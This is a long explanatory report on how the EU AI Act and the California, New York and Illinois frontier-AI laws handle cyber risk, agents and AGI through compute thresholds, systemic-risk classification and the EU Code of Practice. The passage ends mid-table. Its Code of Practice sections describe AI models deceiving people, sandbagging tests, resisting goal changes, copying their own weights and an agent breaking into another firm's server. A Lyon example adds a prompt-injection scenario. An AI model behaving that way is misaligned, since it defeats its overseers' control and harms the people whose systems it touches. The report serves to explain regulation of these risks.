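# How AI laws written for general-purpose models deal with cyber risk, autonomous agents and AGI

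## What these laws regulate and how they decide who is covered

General-purpose AI models are large neural networks that can write a letter, translate a contract or fix a computer program without being built specifically for any of those tasks. The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal about AI products. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting it, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In September 2025, California enacted a law for companies that train the most capable models, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

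In 2026 three developments tested these laws. Models became able to carry out serious cyberattacks, AI agents acted on real computer systems without authorization, and leading laboratories spoke openly about building superintelligence. Whether a law applied to these developments depended more on whether it regulates uses of AI, models, or companies than on how alarming the development was.

### Uses, models and companies

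Rules about how AI is used came first, and they still make up much of the AI Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants. The Commission considers most AI systems to pose little or no risk.

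A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose, the use that the maker names in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program that ranks photographs by sharpness does not concern the regulator, but it becomes high-risk if the maker adapts it to rank job applicants. Europe has long regulated toys and lifts in roughly this way, and the method works when the maker knows what the product is for. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because thousands of customers will choose the uses later.

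The chapter on general-purpose models therefore ties duties to the model, regardless of how it is used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this by noting that a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has to understand that model before it can meet its own obligations. So the company behind the model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess and reduce risk.

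American states chose to regulate the companies that develop AI models. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and all the developers it covers to report serious safety incidents, but developers don't need a permit to release a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, defends this approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The drawback is that each developer largely sets its own risk thresholds.

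The three designs can overlap in a single case. Suppose a bank uses an AI scoring tool in deciding to turn down a loan. In Europe, credit scoring is classed as high-risk, and the rules for that class apply to both the firm that sells the tool and the bank that uses it. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties for the model. If that company is a large Californian developer, it must also publish its safety framework, whether or not any bank uses the model.

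### Models, systems and who answers for them

An AI system is what people use, and a model is the trained core inside it. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that OpenAI had built around the model GPT-3.5, with a text box and user accounts. The AI Act's list of definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found about twice as many definitions of systems as of models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface.

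Real cases have depended on the difference between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material because components they had added around the model had elicited it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Those disclosures did not change the model, which may well have still contained the data.

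Responsibility follows the same division. A provider develops a model or a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and the supermarket chain that uses the software to choose whom to interview is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe is neither, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A company that retrains another company's model can also become a provider. The European Commission expects this when the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

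Most of the EU duties for models start to apply when a model is placed on the market, meaning that a provider first makes it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, paid or free. A company does this, for example, when it first lets French customers call its model over the internet or when it puts a chatbot built on that model in an app store. The European Commission also counts use of a model inside the company for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

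It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that stays in the laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and they expect a provider to notify the Commission once it can foresee that the model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, sometimes before training ends. These two positions are hard to reconcile. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

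California avoids part of this difficulty. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a sufficiently large model, whether or not they release it. Some duties apply only when a developer deploys a new model, such as the duty to publish a report. The statute defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.

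Three more terms recur in the events of 2026, and neither Article 3 nor California's list of definitions includes any of them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little supervision. For example, a chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon lists some, while an agent compares them, fills in the airline's form and pays with a stored card. Both may use the same model, so in legal terms an agent is a kind of system. The EU definition of a system can cover agents because it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

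Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, such as a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, argue its tax case and write its software as well as professionals do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people, such as a system that could design drugs better than a whole pharmaceutical company. Neither term has a settled legal definition, and that could soon matter. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with bipartisan support in Washington. The EU's bar for a "general-purpose" model is far lower than AGI, as the numbers below show.

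### Counting the computation

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so these laws use the amount of arithmetic in its training as a proxy. They count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law treats a model as highly capable, or at least as worth monitoring.

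The number of parameters in an ordinary language model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on give a good estimate of the computation used to train it.

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

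Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. To exceed California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so counting all of them would overestimate the compute. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In an example from the European Commission, 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts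 either method, with an error of up to 30 percent.

The EU scheme has two thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. This is a low bar, corresponding to about one billion parameters and a large body of data, and by the summer of 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP.

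The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm specific to such models. A provider may contest the presumption but must provide the evidence. The Commission will not accept safety measures as an argument, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

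### What the count leaves out

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its own examples illustrate this at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with 600 million parameters exceeds it because its developer trained it on far more text.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", opens a larger gap. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate the training text, unless that text is public, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token,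 and training the student adds 2.4 × 10^23. The total is about 4.2 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. Including the teacher's own training would bring the total to about 4 × 10^25. The count also doesn't measure how much of the teacher's skill the student picks up, which varies from case to case. California's statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, but it does not mention distillation.

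The training figure also leaves out the computation a model does when it is used. A developer can let a finished model reason at length before it answers, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. By the same arithmetic, the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a thousand-token answer, and a thousand times as much if it first writes a million tokens of working. The second answer may be far better, but the training figure, and therefore the model's legal class, stays the same.

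Tools are also left out. A model with a web browser, a command line and stored notes from earlier sessions can do things it could not do as a plain chatbot, even without further training. This is probably the most serious omission for agents, since tools turn a model into an agent. The Commission takes some account of tools by strongly advising any provider that contests its model's classification to describe the tools it expects the model to use.

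Lawmakers knew most of this when they chose compute. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and a single number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. The threshold is a poor measure of danger but a much better way to decide which companies must start looking for it, provided someone can correct the threshold's mistakes. The EU has more freedom to make such corrections than California does. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, and it can adjust the threshold itself. According to the AGORA copy of California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to act for those changes to take effect.

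### The laws by December 2026

The standard American threshold has become 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act applies it to models developed, deployed or operating in the state (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), and a new state office can make rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois closely follows the thresholds of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit for developers with revenue above $500 million, which starts in 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, has the same 10^26 threshold (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called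 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), but Congress had not passed it by late November. The table lists the duties for models and their developers in the EU and the three states.

| Law | Applies from | Trigger for coverage | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP and output of language, images or video | European Commission, through its AI Office; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
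| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same dates | Capabilities on a level with the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | The same |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starting to; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | State Attorney General |
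| New York, Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | 1 January 2027 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; heavier duties for large developers | State Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services makes rules |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; audits above $500 million in annual revenue | State Attorney General |

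## 2021 to 2024: the EU adds general-purpose models to a law about products

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, did not include the concept of general-purpose models, according to *Zooming in on AI*, a guide to the Act by the law firm A&O Shearman. Lawmakers introduced it over the next two and a half years, partly because the technology changed during the negotiations. They kept the product rules and added a separate set of rules for models.

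### Why the product rules did not fit

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the Act's product rules to existing product-safety legislation. The rules rely on conformity assessment, in which a maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. The maker checks the product against its intended purpose. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must train it on data suited to that purpose and state how accurate the rankings are.

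Suppose that in 2021 a small Dutch firm had built such software on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI rented out over the internet. Because the firm had chosen the purpose, the draft would have made it responsible for training data it had never seen and could not change. The high-risk rules would not have applied to OpenAI, which had chosen the data but named no high-risk purpose. If the draft had instead treated GPT-3 itself as high-risk because somebody might rank applicants with it, OpenAI would have had to test the model for every sensitive use a customer might think of.

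### From the Council's first draft to the December compromise

The Council of the EU, in which the national governments negotiate, first tried to avoid regulating the makers of such models. Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021, and its November draft stated that putting a "general purpose AI system" on the market would not by itself bring the system under the law. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would take on the provider's duties, so the Dutch firm's position did not change.

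A year later the governments changed their minds. The position they agreed on 6 December 2022 extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, once the Commission worked out how to adapt them. A maker could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to influence the text.

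The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with ChatGPT in mind. It proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The duties would have applied however a model was used. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models in an EU database. Parliament's text had no compute threshold, so a start-up would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

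France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in a joint paper in November 2023 that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models could and could not do. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, that hoped to compete with the American laboratories.

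By the time France, Germany and Italy objected, negotiators had held four rounds of talks and general-purpose models were among the issues still open, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). They reached a deal in a fifth round, from 6 to 8 December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and only providers of the most capable models would have to manage risk. As a concession to the three countries, providers could use codes of practice to comply, but the duties stayed in the law, with fines that would start a year after the duties did.

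The compute threshold was also a compromise. The Council wanted 10^26 FLOP, Parliament wanted a figure below 10^25, and they settled on 10^25. At the Council's figure, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2024).

### The rules article by article

Definitions in Article 3 determine how far the rules for models extend. Under point 63, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many products. The definition does not specify how much generality is significant. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so each new leading model raises the standard.

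Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and their users. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In the European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

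The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after it learns that the model will. It may argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the argument is too weak, the Commission must reject it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

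Article 53 sets duties for providers of all general-purpose models. It addresses the Dutch firm's problem by requiring providers to give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this information or keep technical documentation for the regulator, as a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

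For those models, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty is about protecting the model and the computers it runs on from thieves and intruders. If the model itself breaks into a hospital's network, the relevant duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

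Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. This adds to the doubt about whether the Act covers a model that has not been released.

### Cyberattacks, control and autonomy in the 2024 text

Lawmakers in 2023 foresaw much of what happened later. The AI Act's *Recital 110* describes the risks that the chapter is meant to address. They include offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and unintended control problems when a model does not follow human intent. They also include models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that use tools to interfere with critical infrastructure. A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but it imposes no duties. The binding text of Article 55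 refers only to "systemic risks", so providers have to look elsewhere to find out which risks to test for.

Autonomy and tools also appear in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces all seven. The first three are the model's size, its data and the computation used to train it. The fourth is the kind of input and output, such as biological sequences, and the fifth covers test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

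This lets the Commission deal with a capable agent built on a model trained with modest compute. Suppose a provider trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and releases it with access to a command line and enough autonomy to work overnight unsupervised. The compute presumption does not apply, but the Commission can treat the model's autonomy and tools as reasons to designate it. The Commission must still find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and someone has to bring the model to its attention.

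The Act does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models, so a general-purpose model that matched people at most intellectual work would almost certainly fall into the systemic-risk class without any amendment. Its provider would have the same four duties as the provider of any other model in that class. The Act does not require a permit for such a model or forbid anyone to build it.

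### Whether high capability is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the systemic-risk class, or whether the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it.

The wording of Article 51 suggests that capability alone is enough to classify a model as one with systemic risk. A model "shall be classified" this way if it meets any of the listed conditions, and one of them is having high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 gives the reason, which is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. On this view, the legislature has already linked capability to systemic risk, so the regulator does not need to prove the link for each model.

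Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the articles together and conclude instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as a systemic risk. Otherwise, they argue, every frontier model would count as one even if it posed no such risk, and the separate definition in point 65, with its requirements about market impact and spread, would add little.

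Article 52 contains evidence for both sides. It lets a provider show that a model has the capabilities but not the systemic risk, which would be pointless if high capability were enough on its own. But the provider has to make the case, and the article treats success as an exception. The most natural reading is probably that high capability puts a model in the class unless the provider proves that it doesn't pose the risk. If the Commission had to demonstrate the risk first, there would be no reason to ask providers to disprove it.

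The Commission leaves little room for that defence. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that a provider must base its argument on the model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might pose no systemic risk if its safeguards are near-perfect, but the guidelines rule out this argument. A provider has a better chance with test results showing that its model performs well below the leading models despite the computing power used to train it. But this disputes how capable the model is, without showing that a highly capable model can be free of systemic risk.

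The phrase "specific to" is also hard to interpret. If it refers to whole categories of risk, cyberattacks might not count, since older and weaker models can also help write malicious code. Hacker and colleagues find it more convincing to compare levels of risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so one can ask whether the best models make that combination significantly worse.

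Suppose a criminal group has a 2 percent chance of causing €500 million of damage with last year's models and a 10 percent chance with the newest one. The newest model raises the expected damage from €10 million to €50 million, and that increase is specific to its capabilities. If last year's models already gave the group a 10 percent chance, the expected damage would still be €50 million, but it would not be specific to the newest model and might not legally count as a systemic risk.

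By the same logic, a model can leave the class as it ages, because newer models can overtake it while it remains exactly as dangerous. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They would prefer the Act to define systemic risk without comparing a model to the most advanced ones, and to state separately which providers have to manage that risk. A compute threshold could still limit the duties to large companies, but the reason for it would be cost and enforcement rather than the definition of risk.

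In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Carey argues that the Act has turned uncertainty about these models into a legal category without resolving it. Christoph Winter, who edits a scholarly commentary on the chapter, takes a milder view. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), he says that many of the chapter's key provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The dispute may not matter much for a leading language model that can find and exploit software flaws, since such a model has the capabilities and very likely the risk. It matters more for models that are dangerous in one field.

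### Powerful models that do only one thing

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, so a dangerous model could fall outside the rules because it is too specialised. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, using ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A biologist gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download.

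Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based this estimate on the model's documentation, not laboratory tests, and acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much to the real danger. Their legal argument does not depend on the exact size of the risk. They argue that if the Act is meant to cover biological weapons, as recital 110 suggests, it should at least require someone to check models for this risk.

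The Act gives some support for treating ESM3 as general-purpose. Recital 98 suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data). Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but it applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and the Commission's guidelines make it hard for ESM3 to qualify. ESM3 does not generate language or any other output listed in the guidelines' indicative criterion, and the guidelines give models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose.

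The compute figures weaken the case further. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, the one anyone can download, which would put it above the guidelines' lower threshold of 10^23. But the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version misses the criterion on both compute and language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

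Suppose a company builds a model only for breaking into computer systems. The easiest way would be to train a general language model further on examples of successful attacks. The result would still read and write English and would probably still be general-purpose. But under the Commission's rule, the company would become a provider only if its further training used more than a third of the original computation, and a few weeks of specialised training would probably use less. The original provider would remain responsible for the model it released, while the company that made the hacking tool might have no duties under the chapter.

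The company could also train a model from scratch on program code, network traffic and records of past intrusions. Whether this model generates language is debatable. Program code is text and contains many English words, but the guidelines single out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and Qureshi and colleagues take this to mean human language. Even a model that writes fluent text can fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model if it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines' example is a model that sings song lyrics.

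The company would say that its model has one task, breaking in. The Commission could reply that breaking in involves several tasks, including mapping a network, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, stealing passwords and covering the traces. Qureshi and colleagues make the same kind of argument for ESM3, which predicts protein structures, designs new proteins and identifies what existing ones do. If a court sided with the company, the model's danger would not affect its classification. The Commission could not use Annex XIII to designate the model even if the company trained it with 10^26 FLOP and gave it complete autonomy.

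The Act's rules on uses would not fill the gap, because they neither ban attacking computers nor class it as a high-risk use. Criminal law fills part of it through a 2013 EU directive, which requires member states to punish people who sell tools for attacking information systems with the intention that the tools be used to commit crimes. A company that sells to licensed security testers has no such intention, and the directive does not require it to assess what other people could do with its model.

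How often this will happen is uncertain. Hacking requires reading manuals, error messages and other people's emails, so a developer building a hacking model has a strong technical reason to start from a general language model. Developers are therefore more likely to retrain an existing model than to build one from scratch, and the third-of-compute rule probably leaves a bigger gap for cyber risk than the language criterion does.

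Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies, and the Commission could adopt the quickest ones itself. It could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate a model like ESM3 directly, or revise its guidelines so that a model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks within one field. The revised guidelines would also cover harmless models, perhaps including some for weather, but their providers would have only the basic duties of Article 53 unless the Commission designated the models too. It would be more reliable to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any dangerous model, general or not, but that would require new legislation.

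## 2025: the EU Code of Practice names cyber offence and loss of control

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it names no tests and sets no level of danger at which a company should hold a model back. On 10 July 2025, about three weeks before these duties took effect, the Commission received a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how providers can meet them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

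Two of the Code's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, each with detailed measures. The drafters expected the safety and security chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their accompanying statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

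### The four named risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whether or not it believes its model poses them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of a large population. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to the electricity supply or to democratic processes.

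Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can enable such attacks by helping people who previously lacked the skill, or by making skilled attackers more damaging, for instance by automatically finding software flaws or attacking many targets at once. They define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The causes they list include a model deceiving people, copying itself, resisting changes to its goals, and building or improving other AI without human involvement.

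For signatories, this largely settles whether cyberattacks are a risk "specific to" the most advanced models. A signatory cannot skip the assessment on the grounds that older models also write malicious code, but it may still conclude that its own model adds little risk. The list also went further than the companies' own policies at the time. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos found that no company's framework covered all four risks comprehensively. Anthropic's did not fully manage cyber offence, and Meta's left out loss of control.

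Some behaviour of agents fits neither definition well. For example, an agent asked to speed up a customer's database might break into another company's server to use its computing power. The definition of cyber offence mostly concerns malicious actors, and nobody here intended an attack. Loss of control is a closer fit, but the customer could have switched the agent off at any moment. The examples in both definitions are open-ended, so a careful provider would test for this behaviour under both headings, though a less careful one might decide that it belongs under neither.

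### Capabilities, tendencies and tools

Providers must also consider where a risk could come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (which it calls "propensities") and 13 features of the model's setting, and providers may also have to consider sources it doesn't list.

| Group | Possible sources of risk |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Cyberattack; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious and lasting violations of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; working autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including noticing a test; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling several media, such as images and sound; using tools, including operating a computer; controlling physical systems |
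| Tendencies | Departing from what people intend or value; using its abilities harmfully; producing false information; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding or clashing with other AI systems |
| Tools and setting | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; speed and scale; manner of release; degree of human oversight; how easily someone could remove the safeguards or steal the model; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of explainability; interaction with other AI systems; unsuitable uses |

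"Lawlessness" covers a model that acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have, a description that fits the agent on the other company's server fairly well. Automating AI research counts as a separate source of risk, so a model that mainly speeds up its developer's own work still needs to be assessed for that risk.

The chapter applies to models, not systems, but Samwald and colleagues expect providers to take account of the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee them. This covers part of what the compute threshold leaves out, but only for models already in the systemic-risk class.

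### One model goes through the procedure

A hypothetical company in Lyon has signed the Code and trains a model using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to sell the model as a coding agent that has a command line and internet access and repairs customers' software overnight.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will judge the risk of its models. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Because notification is due early, the company will often have to confirm the Framework before it has the final test results.

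The most important part of the Framework is the set of risk tiers. For cyber offence, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Lyon company tests its models on 40 practice networks. A model reaches tier 2 if it can take over ten of them with an expert's guidance, and tier 3 if it can take over four alone. The company will sell a model without restrictions below tier 2, only with safeguards in tier 2, and not at all in tier 3. It must also estimate when it will have a model in the next tier.

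Cyber offence is already on the list of risks, so the company can go straight to writing scenarios. In one, a ransomware gang uses the agent to find a flaw in hospital software. In another, a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent act against the customer whose network it is working in. To decide what to test, the company then traces each scenario step by step, asking where the attackers would get access, which steps the agent would make faster and when a defender might notice.

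The tests must be at least state of the art, and the testers must try as hard as the attackers in the scenarios would. They use a version of the agent with as few safeguards as possible and give it the tools it will have as a product, plenty of time to reason and, where useful, extra training. They must also watch for sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately does badly. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough time for most evaluations. The agent takes over 12 networks with guidance and one alone, which puts it in tier 2. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may express them in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

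Outside evaluators then test the agent too. They need expertise in cyberattacks and must not depend on the company financially or take instructions from it. The company can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one that has already been through the procedure and is no more dangerous. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but must then count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

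A company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve later and people may get round the safeguards. The Lyon company therefore sets its limit at two unaided takeovers rather than four. The agent managed one, so the company may sell it, but only with safeguards. If it had managed three, the company would have had to keep it off the market, or restrict or change it, and then assess the risk again.

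The company trains the agent to refuse to attack systems, monitors its commands and gives the full version only to security firms it has vetted. Safeguards have to withstand people who try to break them, so the testers now pose as customers and try to trick the agent. They take over two networks with guidance, down from 12, and the company decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

Someone who stole the model's weights (its trained parameters) could train the safeguards away, so the company must protect the weights and state which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must add a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. The measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks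 on staff and limits on how fast data can leave. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. With a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than nine days, which would give security staff a chance to notice.

The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models, so the company also has to stop the agent from copying its own weights to outside systems, for example by running it in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The company would be exempt from the security commitment only if a more capable model were already publicly available to download.

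Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. It must update the report if new tools, more computing power or an incident undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The table shows how the Code divides the work between the company and the AI Office.

| Step | What the company decides | What the AI Office can check |
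|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Which risks to add to the four | How the company searched for them |
| Model scenarios | How many to write, and in how much detail | The results, and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model |
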